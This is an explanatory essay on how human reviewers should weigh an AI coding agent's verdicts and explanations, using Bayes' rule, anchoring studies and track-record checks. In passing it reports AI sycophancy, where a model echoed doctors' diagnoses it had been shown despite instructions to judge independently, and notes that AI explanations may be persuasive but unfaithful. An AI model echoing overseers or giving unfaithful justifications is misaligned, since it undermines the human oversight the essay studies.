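# When human overseers should revise their beliefs because of AI explanations

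## The overseer's decision and the terms needed to describe it

In human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI), a person judges whether to accept an AI system's output before anyone acts on it. That person, called the overseer or reviewer, might be a dermatologist checking a program's assessment of a skin lesion or an engineer reviewing code that a program wrote. The European Union's AI Act calls for human oversight in high-stakes applications. Usually, the AI makes a recommendation and the person makes the final decision. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compares this arrangement with an alternative.

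Many AI systems now give reasons along with their answers. An explanation, broadly, is anything an AI offers in support of an answer. A reviewer who can see reasons has more chances to catch a mistake. But a system can also argue well for a wrong answer, and a reviewer short of time may find the argument easier to read than the material it is about. So it matters when, and by how much, an explanation should change a competent reviewer's mind.

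### A software change that needs approval

In an invented example, an AI coding agent has rewritten the code that retries failed payments in an online shop. It submits the work as a pull request, a proposed change that a colleague must review before it is merged into the main code. The reviewer must decide whether the change is safe, meaning that merging it will not introduce a serious fault. The AI says it is safe and gives three reasons: the change touches a single function, every test passes, and no customer can pay twice because each payment has a unique identifier.

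Reviews like hers are already routine at some firms. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026, while the share of AI-authored pull requests rose from near zero to about 90%. The number of changes per reviewer about doubled, and a growing share of human reviews were approvals with no comment. Developers did not undo merged changes more often than before, so the thinner reviewing did not visibly let more faults through. The company was unusually keen on AI, and most firms have probably not gone as far.

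Reviewers say they hold AI-written changes to a different standard. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) asked 239 practitioners matched questions about human-written and AI-written changes. For human-written changes, 41.0% said that tests of the risky behaviour most often satisfy them, and 28.5% named their own reasoning through the critical cases. For AI-written changes, 55.2% named their own reasoning and only 23.8% named tests. Explanations ranked low in both cases, with 15.9% saying they would approve a human-written change on the strength of its author's explanation and 8.8% saying they would approve an AI-written change on the strength of what the human prompter or the accompanying description says about it. These are questionnaire answers, and the same people may behave differently when they have forty changes to review.

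### What the reviewer can revise

After reading the AI's verdict and reasons, the reviewer may change how likely she thinks it is that the code is safe, whether she approves it, and what she writes in the review. Much confusion about "trusting AI" comes from treating these three changes as one.

A reviewer's credence in a claim is how likely she thinks it is, on a scale from 0 to 100%. The term comes from Bayesian epistemology, the study of how degrees of belief should respond to evidence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, many Bayesians consider the question of whether a credence is high enough to accept a claim outright secondary. A reviewer has to settle that question because someone is waiting for her to answer yes or no.

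Her decision to approve depends on her credence and on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. Suppose merging an unsafe payments change does nine times as much harm as holding up a safe one. Approval then makes sense only if she thinks the change is at least nine times as likely to be safe as unsafe, which is a credence of 90%. For a change to the colour of a button, 60% might be enough. The harm from an error can also differ between an AI's positive and negative answers. *When is using AI the rational choice? (2025)* describes a simulation with a separate acceptance threshold for each, so a user can accept a positive answer at fairly low confidence but require much higher confidence for a negative one, where an error means a missed case.

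Two people with the same credence can therefore decide differently, and so can one person on two occasions. Rahman and colleagues asked what reviewers do when part of a change is probably not wrong but they cannot verify it in time. If a human wrote the code, 19.4% would block the change until someone resolved the doubt, compared with 43.9% if an AI wrote it. The description of the doubtful part was the same in both cases, so the difference suggests a stricter threshold for AI-written code, though some respondents may have taken "probably" to mean a lower probability when an AI wrote the code.

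Her written record is a separate matter, because other people will use it as evidence. She might record her own assessment of the code, or the view she reached after reading the AI's verdict. If her note partly repeats the AI's verdict, a manager who already has that verdict and treats the note as an independent human opinion will count that verdict twice.

None of the three is quite the same as trust. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, treat trust as an attitude towards a system and reliance as observable behaviour, such as taking its advice. The two do not always rise together. Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review*, showed 34 participants real code changes with an AI's accept-or-reject verdict, either alone, with review comments, or with comments plus explanations placed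 next to highlighted lines of code. Participants gave the fullest version the highest trust ratings (3.99 out of 5), but they agreed with the AI most often (89.22% of the time) when they saw comments without the inline explanations. Agreement does not prove good judgement either, since a person can agree with a wrong verdict.

### Kinds of explanation

"Explanation" covers material of very different kinds, and the reviewer may meet several of them in one pull request:

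- A post-hoc rationale is a justification that the system writes after it has produced its answer.
- A reasoning trace is the text that a model generates on the way to its answer, though the reviewer may see only a summary of it.
- A heatmap colours the parts of the input that supposedly weighed most in the answer, such as regions of a scan or lines of code.
- A stated probability is a number that the system attaches to its own answer, such as "95% likely to be safe".
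- A citation points to something outside the answer, for instance a page of documentation or a test log.
- A machine-checkable proof is a formal argument that a separate program can verify step by step, for exactly the property that somebody wrote down and no other.

The inline explanations in the study by Gao and colleagues were post-hoc rationales. Their system prompted a language model for a verdict with reasons, then prompted it again to explain that feedback and highlight the relevant code. The resulting explanation may have described what produced the verdict, or it may only have sounded reasonable.

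An explanation is faithful if it reports what produced the answer, and checkable if the reviewer can test its steps without trusting its source. An explanation can have one of these properties and lack the other. Even if the AI's remark about unique payment identifiers played no part in its verdict, the reviewer can open the code and see whether the identifiers are there. But a faithful account of the model's computation might contain more numbers than anyone could read. The reviewer can usually find out whether a step is checkable by trying to check it, while faithfulness is harder to establish. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that researchers often cannot trace how a particular input leads to a particular output, and that techniques for looking inside models can mislead people who use them incorrectly.

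### How far one verdict should move her

The AI first answers "safe", without an explanation. How strongly this answer supports the change being safe depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the answer is if the change is safe than if it is unsafe. If an AI calls every change safe, the ratio is 1, and its answer should not alter anyone's beliefs about whether a change is safe.

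Bayes' rule gives the size of the move. The rule is simplest in odds, where the odds of a claim are its probability divided by the probability that it is false. A credence of 50% is odds of 1, and a credence of 75% is odds of 3. In the wording of Arbital's *Bayes' rule*, prior odds times likelihood ratio equals posterior odds, or in plainer terms:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Written out for the software change, with E for the evidence:

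P(safe | E) / P(unsafe | E) = [P(safe) / P(unsafe)] × [P(E | safe) / P(E | unsafe)]

The old odds should already reflect the base rate, which is how common safe changes are among changes of this sort. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* stresses that evidence enters the calculation only through the likelihood ratio. If an AI says "safe" for 90% of safe changes and 30% of unsafe ones, its "safe" verdict therefore shifts the odds by the same factor as one from an AI with rates of 45% and 15%, because the ratio is 3 in both cases.

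Suppose half of all such changes are safe, so the reviewer starts at odds of 1. She reads the code, likes most of it, and raises her probability that the change is safe to 60%, or odds of 1.5. The AI labels 90% of safe changes and 30% of unsafe ones "safe", so that label has a likelihood ratio of 3. If the AI gives this change that label, her odds become 1.5 × 3 = 4.5, which is a probability of 4.5 / 5.5, or about 82%.

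Counting cases gives the same result. Of 1,000 changes that look to the reviewer like this one, 600 are safe and 400 are not. The AI calls 540 of the safe changes and 120 of the unsafe ones safe, so 540 of its 660 "safe" verdicts, or 82%, are right. If she put her credence at 90% because the AI recognises 90% of safe changes, she would be confusing how often safe changes get the verdict "safe" with how often changes with that verdict are safe.

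If the AI had labeled the change "unsafe", her credence that the change was safe should have moved more, from 60% to about 18%. The AI gives that label to 10% of safe changes and 70% of unsafe ones, a likelihood ratio of one seventh.

At 82%, she has good reason to be more confident than she was, but she is not confident enough to approve. Her odds are 4.5 to 1, and with the costs assumed earlier she needs 9 to 1. She could look for more evidence, including in the AI's explanation.

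The multiplication assumes that her errors and the AI's are independent, given whether the change is safe. Among unsafe changes, this means the AI must be no more likely to say "safe" about those that fooled her than about the rest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's rule for multiplying likelihood ratios has the same condition. The condition often fails, because a fault that is hard for a person to spot may also be hard for a program. Suppose the AI says "safe" for 60% of the unsafe changes that look to her as this one does, rather than 30%. The likelihood ratio then falls to 1.5, and her credence should rise only to about 69%.

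Berger and colleagues combined ten datasets, from skin cancer diagnosis to deepfake detection, and looked at cases in which an unaided person and an AI disagreed and a second unaided person broke the tie. The second person was right 71% of the time when the AI was right, but only 47% of the time when the AI was wrong, even though the first person had answered those cases correctly. The cases the AI gets wrong seem to be harder for people as well. Berger and colleagues' mathematical model assumes independence for simplicity, as does the calculation behind the 82% figure.

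Extra information never makes decisions worse on average for a reasoner who follows Bayes' rule and knows how far the two sources overlap. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration (2026)* shows that this guarantee fails for people who misjudge the overlap, and that an informative AI signal can then leave them with worse decisions than no signal.

In practice, people do not revise their beliefs as Bayes' rule prescribes. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, asked 377 people how likely it was that a person in a photograph was over 21, showed them an AI's recommendation, and asked again. With a likelihood ratio of 3, Bayes' rule raises a 50% estimate by 25 points and a 5% estimate by only 9. The participants did roughly the reverse, moving most when the AI contradicted a strong opinion and less when they had been unsure. This pattern held even among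 the half or so who had learned how often the AI gave each recommendation for people over and under 21. The other half did not know the AI's error rates, so they had no single correct answer without further assumptions. The reviewer is in the same position as this second group until someone supplies the 90% and 30% figures.

### Terms for good and bad reliance

Calibration is the match between how confident a person is and how often that person is right. When a calibrated reviewer gives AI verdicts an 80% chance of being correct, about 80% of them are. Discrimination is the ability to tell correct verdicts from incorrect ones. A reviewer can be calibrated without being able to discriminate. With the invented rates, the AI is right about 80% of all changes, so a reviewer who assigned 80% to every verdict without reading the code would be calibrated, but the ratings would not help separate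 correct verdicts from incorrect ones. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers et al., 2024) measures both calibration and discrimination against the language model's own confidence, and reports that users given the default explanations tended to overestimate how accurate the answers were.

Discrimination also differs from a general readiness to accept advice. In the datasets of Berger and colleagues, people who first disagreed with the AI adopted its view 34% of the time when it was right and about 20% of the time when it was wrong. Urging them to listen to the AI more might raise both figures without making them better at telling good advice from bad.

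Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system's output and to discount evidence against it. An overseer would show this bias by dropping a worry about a missing check in the payments code only because the AI's output was "safe", but not by moving from 60% to 82% based on a known record.

Deference means giving a source's judgement special weight because it is better placed to know. In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) asks when an AI deserves deference, and whether its judgement should then replace a person's own reasons (preemption) or be added to them as one strong reason among others (the total evidence view).

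The reviewer first records her 60% estimate, before she sees the AI's verdict. She then checks whether the AI's record covers changes like this one, weighs the verdict, and then weighs the explanation, considering whether she can tell a sound one from an unsound one. She also has to guard against the known errors in both directions, keep her check independent of an AI she also learns from, and measure whether she revises by the right amount.

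## Recording a judgement before seeing the AI's

Under Bayes' rule, the reviewer of the payments change multiplies her odds by the same factors whether she reads the code or the AI's verdict first. But this assumes that she can judge the code as though she had never seen the verdict, and people are bad at that. A first number or opinion tends to pull later judgements towards it, an effect that psychologists call anchoring. Suppose she sees "safe", reads the code with that verdict in mind, and ends up 82% confident that the change is safe, based on what she takes to be her own reading. She then counts the verdict a second time by raising her credence because the AI agrees with her. Her odds go from 4.5 to 13.5, which is a credence of 93%, and she approves a change that she should have held up.

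Experience does not seem to help much. *Why expertise won't protect you from AI's influence* (Requarth, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents property listings with altered prices. The prices swayed the agents as much as they swayed students. The students admitted this, while the agents mostly insisted that they had relied on the property and the neighbourhood.

Seeing an AI's verdict first can have the same effect. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) gave 150 people in Spain three criminal cases with witness statements and an estimate, supposedly from an AI, of how likely the defendant was to be guilty. In the last case, the estimate contradicted the witnesses. Of the participants who judged that case before seeing the estimate, 66.2% got it right, compared with 36.8% of those who judged it afterwards.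 A second experiment, with 260 people and easier cases, also found that wrong estimates pulled judgements towards them. When the witnesses pointed to innocence and the AI to guilt, people who judged first rated guilt at 18.1 out of 100 on average, compared with 28.2 for those who had already seen the estimate.

A recorded starting point also lets someone work out afterwards how far a reviewer moved. For numerical estimates, researchers often use a figure called the weight of advice:

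weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If a pathologist first estimates the share of tumour cells in a tissue sample at 20%, then sees an AI's estimate of 40% and settles on 30%, the pathologist has moved halfway towards the AI's estimate and so given it a weight of 0.5. That weight can't be calculated without the first estimate, and the estate agents' denials suggest that asking the pathologist later would be a poor substitute for recording it.

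In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling et al., 2026), 28 pathology experts made such estimates alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI. The AI's figure influenced the final estimates almost as much as the experts' own first figures did, and its influence grew when they were short of time. The AI made the estimates more accurate on average, but in about 7% of the assisted assessments, an expert whose first estimate was on the right side of a clinically important threshold followed the AI to the wrong side. Some of these experts might have switched anyway, since an expert's two estimates of the same sample will not always match.

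### The procedure

For the payments change, judging first would go like this:

1. The reviewer inspects the raw material, meaning the changed code, the tests and their output. She leaves the pull request's description closed, because the AI wrote it and its verdict is in there.
2. She writes down a credence and the main reason for it: "60% safe. The retry logic is clear, but I can't see what happens if the card is charged and the connection then drops."
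3. She notes what would change her mind. A passing test of that dropped connection would raise her credence, and a payment identifier that changes between retries would lower it.
4. She opens the AI's verdict, without its reasons, and records her new credence.
5. She reads the explanation and records her credence again.

The last two steps are separate so that she can tell how much the verdict and the reasons each changed her estimate. If she reads them together and goes from 60% to 90%, either could be responsible. If she goes to 82% after the verdict and then to 90% after the reasons, she has treated the reasons as evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2, and she can ask whether they deserve that much weight. Experiments often skip this separation. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) follows a widely used sequence in which participants make a prediction, state their confidence, see the AI's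 prediction and explanation together, and then decide. Comparing the first and last answers measures how much participants relied on the AI, but not how much they relied on the explanation.

Step 3 is there because people treat agreement and disagreement differently. *What's the Difference?* (2026), a paper on AI-assisted self-diagnosis, cites evidence that advice close to a person's own estimate raises confidence even when it barely changes the estimate. It also warns that people may discount advice that contradicts them. If the reviewer has already written that a changing identifier would worry her, she will find it harder to dismiss one. The trials of review order do not test this step on its own, so the case for it rests mostly on common sense.

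The overseer should not edit her first entry later, because it is the only part of the record that the AI could not have influenced. The organisation can file it separately from her final verdict.

### "I don't know" as an entry

Sometimes the reviewer will read the code and have no judgement to record in step 2. She should then enter "I don't know" rather than 50%, which a colleague could mistake for the result of weighing the evidence. She starts from the base rate, and with the earlier figures a "safe" verdict from the AI raises her estimate from 50% to 75%. Colleagues can see from the record that this 75% comes from the base rate and the AI, so they shouldn't count it as a second opinion.

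People seem to give up the option of saying "I don't know" easily once an AI offers them an answer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 participants were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Everyone could decline to answer. Some participants could also get an answer from a language model, and the researchers had chosen questions that this model almost always got wrong. In Studies 1 to 3, participants chose whether to see the model's answer, while in Study 4 it appeared automatically. In Studies 2 to 4, half the participants earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and got nothing for declining.

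The table gives the average share of questions on which participants declined to answer.

| Study | Participants | No AI, unpaid | AI, unpaid | No AI, paid for accuracy | AI, paid for accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 314 | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b | 310 | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2 | 812 | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
| 3 | 843 | 32% | 2% | 41% | 8% |
| 4 | 853 | 35% | 1% | 39% | 7% |

When participants weren't paid for accuracy, those with access to the AI got 9.2% of the questions right, compared with 27.5% for those without it. In Study 2, the only one that measured confidence, unpaid participants with the AI were also far more confident, averaging 75.9 out of 100 compared with 29.6 for those without it.

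Among people who had the AI, payment raised accuracy somewhat, from 10% to 17% in Study 2, from 11% to 16% in Study 3, and from 7% to 14% in Study 4. When they could choose whether to consult the AI, paid participants did so less, though still on more than four questions out of six. But they remained much less willing to decline, and less accurate, than people without the AI. The sums were tiny, and a reviewer whose job or licence is at stake might behave differently.

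These participants may have been acting reasonably. Nobody had told them the model's error rate on such questions, and someone who expects an AI to know about films has a reason to answer. Still, the unpaid AI users answered more questions and got fewer of them right, so some of them must have given up answers they would otherwise have got right. Marcoccia and colleagues leave open whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same extent when the AI is usually correct. They also did not test whether writing down "I don't know" before seeing the AI's answer makes people stick to it, though it would at least leave a record.

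### Trials of human-first and AI-first review

Doctors tried ways of interrupting their own snap judgements before anyone applied the idea to AI advice. These cognitive forcing functions include checklists, diagnostic time-outs and explicitly ruling out an alternative. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three versions with a simulated AI. Their 199 online participants looked at photographs of meals and chose which ingredient had the most carbohydrates and what to replace it with. In one version, they answered before seeing the AI's suggestion and could then change their answer. In another, they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, and in the third, they had to click to see it. Two ordinary designs showed the suggestion and an explanation immediately.

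When the AI named the wrong ingredient, people in the forcing designs followed it 48% of the time, compared with 64% in the ordinary designs. They found the right ingredient 27% of the time, compared with 8%. People with no AI found it 49% of the time on the same meals, so forcing recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost to the bad advice. Across all meals, including those where the AI was right, forcing made no difference (57% against 56%). Deciding first did not do significantly better than waiting or clicking.

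The results from doctors are less favourable to judging first. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, gave 70 US physicians up to six written cases and a customised version of the language model GPT-4. One group saw the AI's diagnosis before giving their own and scored 85%. The other group answered first and then revised, and scored 82%, up from 75% before they saw the AI's answer. The three-point gap could easily be chance, because the trial had the statistical power to detect a difference of 10 points. But the AI-first group scored a statistically significant 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps.

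The AI alone averaged 87% in this trial, so doctors who stayed close to its answers were mostly following good ones. But such an average reveals little about the cases where the AI fails, which are the cases an overseer is there for. The experiment by Agudo and colleagues shows the trade-off more directly. In the two cases where the AI was right, 63.2% of the people who had seen its estimate judged both correctly, compared with 35.1% of those who had not.

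Judging first did not improve the final verdicts much in that experiment either. After the human-first group saw the wrong estimate, the share with the right answer dropped from 66.2% to 43.2%. In the AI-first group, 34.2% answered correctly with the estimate in front of them, and the difference between 43.2% and 34.2% could be due to chance. An organisation that kept only the final answers would therefore have lost most of the benefit of asking people first. The estimate made people unsure more often than it persuaded them. Of the 74 people in the human-first group, 32 chose "medium" probability of guilt and only 10 adopted the AI's verdict.

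*Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) gives more support to bringing the AI in late. People scoring sleep recordings for arousals (brief disturbances of sleep) counted them more accurately when they used the AI as a quality check afterwards than when they had it from the start. Most of them still preferred to have it from the start.

In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the AI also agreed with doctors who answered first partly because it had seen their answers. These doctors pasted their answers into the system, which had instructions to analyse the case independently. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when the doctor had gone first, and 3% of the time when the AI had. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* suggests, as a hypothesis, documenting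 the clinician's and the model's judgements separately before either sees the other's. For the payments change, a comment on the pull request would be a bad place for the reviewer to record an initial judgement if the coding agent can read comments.

### Costs, and lighter versions

The extra time per case is modest. In the physicians' trial, the human-first group took 57 seconds longer per case, a difference that could be due to chance, and 92 seconds longer once the researchers left out six people who had not followed the instructions. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) compared the two orders with 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays of dogs and found no clear difference in time. But for someone who reviews forty code changes a day, an extra 92 seconds on each would add about an hour.

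Too much friction also raises mental effort and can lower performance, according to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026). *Who Does What?* (2026) cites work in which forcing made automation bias worse. The gains may be uneven too. When Buçinca and colleagues counted only fully correct answers on the meals that the AI got wrong, participants who enjoy effortful thinking improved significantly and the others did not.

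A reviewer who is short of time can enter a single number before seeing the AI's answer and keep the full procedure for changes where a mistake would be serious. Hiding the AI's answer behind a button seems to take even less effort, but it may do little by itself. In Study 2 of the film experiments, the unpaid participants had such a button and pressed it for an average of 5.44 of the six questions.

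Attachment to a poor first guess is a more serious problem. The human-first radiologists in the study by Fogliato and colleagues changed only 70 of their 10,560 findings after seeing the AI's, or about 5% of those on which they had disagreed with it. The AI was more accurate than they were (94% against 90%), so many of the disputed findings they kept were probably wrong. When they disagreed with the AI, they were also less likely than the AI-first group to want a colleague's opinion. Doctors in the physicians' trial were more willing to revise their answers. Fourteen of those who answered first never discussed the case with the AI, but all fourteen changed something after reading its analysis. This may be partly because they received a written comparison of their reasoning with the AI's, whereas the radiologists saw only flags and confidence scores.

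Where reviewers resist revising their recorded answers, the 30-second wait is a lighter procedure to try. It gives them time to form a view without a written answer to defend. However, it leaves no record of that view, so nobody can measure whether it later shifts. Buçinca and colleagues did not measure whether waiting makes people more willing to change their minds, so this suggestion is a guess.

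A reviewer who has never worked with the payment provider's software may be unable to form a view unaided, and requiring a number from her would only give her an arbitrary anchor. She can enter "I don't know" and ask for the AI's points as questions before she sees its verdict. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study in which people judged better when they received an AI's assessments as questions than when they received causal explanations or no feedback. For example, the AI's claim that no customer can pay twice would become "What stops a second charge if the shop sends the request again?" The question shows her where to look without giving her the answer. If she still has no view after looking, someone else should review the change.

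## Checking whether the AI's record covers the case at hand

The reviewer of the payments change wrote down her 60% estimate before seeing the AI's verdict. The example has so far assumed that the AI calls 90% of safe changes and 30% of unsafe changes "safe", and how much weight she should give the verdict depends on these two rates. A real reviewer has to get them from the AI's record, meaning its past answers on cases where somebody later found out the truth. She also has to know whether that record applies to the change she is reviewing.

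### Trust without an explanation

Some philosophers hold that a reliable system deserves trust even if nobody can explain its answers. Their view comes from reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if the process that formed it usually produces true beliefs. Durán and Formanek developed a version for computer simulations, called computational reliabilism, in *Grounds for trust* (2018). Durán and Jongsma applied it to medicine in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (2021). They imagine a program, dose-AI, that calculates chemotherapy doses in a way no human can follow. On their view, medical staff can justifiably believe that a dose is right because dose-AI is reliable.

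The evidence for reliability comes from outside the program. Developers compare its output with known solutions and experimental data, and check that a result is not just an artefact of how they built the model. The history of successful and failed implementations and the judgement of experts also count as evidence.

Durán and Jongsma also argue that explanations alone aren't enough for this. Suppose a hospital adds a second program that draws a heatmap of what influenced the first. The doctor now needs a reason to believe the heatmap, and the second program is as opaque as the first. This is a good argument against assuming an explanation is faithful. It is weaker against an explanation that can be checked, since the payments reviewer can look up the identifiers in the code without trusting any account of how the AI works.

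Medicine already relies on treatments that nobody fully understands. *Justifiability and AI* gives the example of paracetamol, which people have trusted for decades although researchers still don't fully know how it relieves pain. *Putting explainable AI in context* quotes the bioethicist Alex John London, who argues that patients suffer when doctors value explanations of how a treatment works above careful tests of whether it works.

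Hildt (2025), in *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, describes a program that listened to emergency calls in Copenhagen and flagged likely cardiac arrests without giving reasons. On recorded calls, it recognised a significantly higher share of cardiac arrests than human dispatchers did, and did so faster. In a live trial, however, dispatchers who received its alerts did not identify significantly more cardiac arrests than those who worked alone. They seem to have tended to disregard the alerts, though no study has established why. The program's alarms were correct less often than the dispatchers' own, so doubting an alert wasn't necessarily unreasonable, even if a reliabilist could say that the dispatchers wasted good evidence because it came without an explanation.

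Reliabilists accept limits to their position. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, stress the difference between justifying a belief and justifying an action, and Durán and Jongsma agree that a justified belief is not enough to act on. In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) adds that reliability is a propensity to be right over an appropriate range of cases, not just a track record. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) defines reliability relative to a task and treats it as providing reasons that further evidence can overturn. So even for a reliabilist, the AI's past successes support its verdict on the payments change only if the past cases were relevantly similar.

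### The same task and the same difficulty

AI systems can be good at one task and poor at a neighbouring one. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how coding agents speed up the company's own research and where their performance is still uneven. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that between 1 August and 18 October, the agents succeeded without human help at an estimated 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems. The estimate was 25% for writing the code that runs finished models and serves them to users.

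AI models are also weak at research judgement. *TASTE*, an Anthropic benchmark by Baig, Joren and Benton, tests whether models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals an experienced researcher preferred. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, was right 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Baig and colleagues estimate that experienced researchers would score 77%.

An average over many tasks can therefore mislead the payments reviewer. Suppose the AI's record includes 1,000 unsafe changes, of which 900 affected page layouts and 100 affected payments. The AI called 240 of the layout changes and 60 of the payments changes "safe". It still mislabelled 30% of unsafe changes overall, but it mislabelled 60% of those affecting payments. If it still recognises 90% of safe payments changes, its "safe" verdict should raise her credence only to 69%, rather than the 82% implied by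 the overall rate.

An AI's record on a task in one place may not carry over to another. Durán cites IBM's Watson for Oncology, a program that recommended cancer treatments. Despite its success in the US, hospitals in South Korea and Denmark found that only a fraction of its outputs matched or came close to their own clinicians' best diagnosis. This disagreement does not prove that the program was wrong, but a doctor in Copenhagen could not tell from its American record whether it was right.

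People don't separate tasks this way on their own. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 people use a simulated AI whose accuracy differed between grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images. For every 10 points higher that participants estimated the AI's accuracy at the end of one task, their starting estimate for the next was 3 to 4 points higher. A little carry-over may be sensible, since success at one task can be weak evidence about another. But a reviewer who has watched an AI fix hundreds of layout bugs should still ask for its record on payments code.

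Difficulty varies within a task too. EconoTimes reports that in October, OpenAI's agents completed an estimated 46% of assignments that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. But human effort is only a rough guide to what is hard for an AI. Bengio and colleagues call AI capabilities "jagged" because leading systems can excel at difficult tasks and fail at simpler ones.

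The reviewer can use her own credence to find a better comparison. She put this change at 60%, whereas most changes in the AI's record may have been obviously fine or obviously broken. If her colleagues also record their credences before seeing the AI's verdict, the firm can check how the AI did on changes that reviewers put between, say, 50% and 70%, where its verdict could make a difference.

### The same version

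An AI's record may come from an earlier system than the one now in use. Between March and October, the estimated success rate of OpenAI's agents on the two-to-four-hour assignments rose from 23% to 46%. OpenAI cautioned that some of this rise may be due to changes in what researchers handed over, rather than to better agents. METR, which evaluates AI models, also finds rapid progress. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, add that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

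An old record will often understate how well a new version performs, but a version that is better on average could still be worse at spotting one kind of payment fault.

Identifying the version requires knowing the model's settings as well as its name. In the tests by Baig and colleagues, Fable 5 scored 48% at low reasoning effort and 60% at the maximum. Swapping the order of the two proposals shifted some models' probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. If the firm tested its coding agent at maximum effort and then lowered the setting to save money, the test results no longer apply to the agent the reviewer is dealing with.

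One remedy is to keep a private set of past changes with known outcomes and test every new version of the model on it, using the same settings the firm will use. The set has to stay private because a model trained on the answers would score higher than it would on new changes.

### Outcomes scored independently

An AI's measured accuracy can depend on whether the person scoring its past answers saw them before judging the cases. Suppose the AI gave 1,000 verdicts, of which 200 were wrong. A scorer who judges the cases without seeing the verdicts finds all 200 errors. Another scorer reads each verdict first and accepts half of the wrong ones, so the AI's recorded accuracy is 90% instead of 80%. An experiment by Agudo and colleagues with criminal cases showed that seeing an AI's verdict first can pull people's judgments toward it. Drift in reviewers' standards over months of working with an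 AI can distort the scores in a similar way.

Later events are better evidence than a reviewer's agreement. If customers were charged twice, for example, the firm will have issued refunds. But such evidence exists only for changes that somebody merged. When the AI labels a change unsafe and the reviewer holds it back, the firm doesn't find out whether the AI was right. The firm can then count the unsafe changes the AI missed but not the ones it caught, and it needs both counts to calculate the 30%. To get them, someone who hasn't seen the AI's verdicts would have to examine a random sample of all the changes, including those held back.

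Even a scorer the AI has not influenced may be using a bad answer key. Durán discusses a program that two computer scientists, Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang, built in 2016 to label people as criminals or non-criminals from their ID photographs. The program put roughly 95% of about 1,850 photographs in the right category. When Wu and Zhang assigned the labels at random and retrained the program, its accuracy fell to 48%, which suggests it had found some real pattern in the original photographs.

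Durán argues that this record still gives no one a reason to believe that a person is a criminal. Criminality depends on laws and on social and economic circumstances, which a face does not show. The program learned to pick out photographs of people convicted by courts or wanted by police, and whatever distinguished those photographs from the others may have nothing to do with crime.

### Enough cases

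Suppose the AI's record passes all these checks and contains no errors in 300 independent cases. That doesn't show that its error rate is zero. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of 300 correct answers in a row would be 0.99 multiplied by itself 300 times, or about 5%. The upper 95% bound on the error rate, written p, is the rate at which a clean run would have exactly a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^300 = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 1%

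If the AI's record contains no errors, dividing 3 by the number of cases gives an approximate upper bound on its error rate. The bound is nearly 10% for 30 cases and 0.1% for 3,000. At an error rate of 1%, a firm that merges 10,000 changes a year relying on the AI would be wrong about 100 of them. The cases must also be independent, because the firm learns little more from 300 near-copies of one change than from a single case.

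Even so, for the payments reviewer, 300 verdicts without a mistake may be weaker evidence than they seem. Only the verdicts on unsafe changes show how often the AI calls an unsafe change "safe". If 15 of the 300 changes were unsafe, the AI caught all 15, and the upper bound on its miss rate is about 18%. At that rate, a "safe" verdict has a likelihood ratio of about 5.5, which would raise her credence from 60% to 89%, just short of the 90% she needs to approve. This estimate is deliberately cautious, because the true miss rate is probably well below 18%.

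The checks also conflict, because the more closely she matches past cases to this one, the fewer she has left. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. One way to handle it is the Beta-Binomial model, which Biswas and colleagues use as their standard for learning from experience. It represents a starting belief as a number of imagined past successes and failures, and a person then adds the real ones.

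Say the AI has missed 30% of unsafe changes of all kinds, and the reviewer treats this as equivalent to 10 imagined payments changes, of which it missed 3. The firm then finds 6 real unsafe payments changes, of which the AI missed 3. Her new estimate of the miss rate is

(3 + 3) / (10 + 6) = 37.5%

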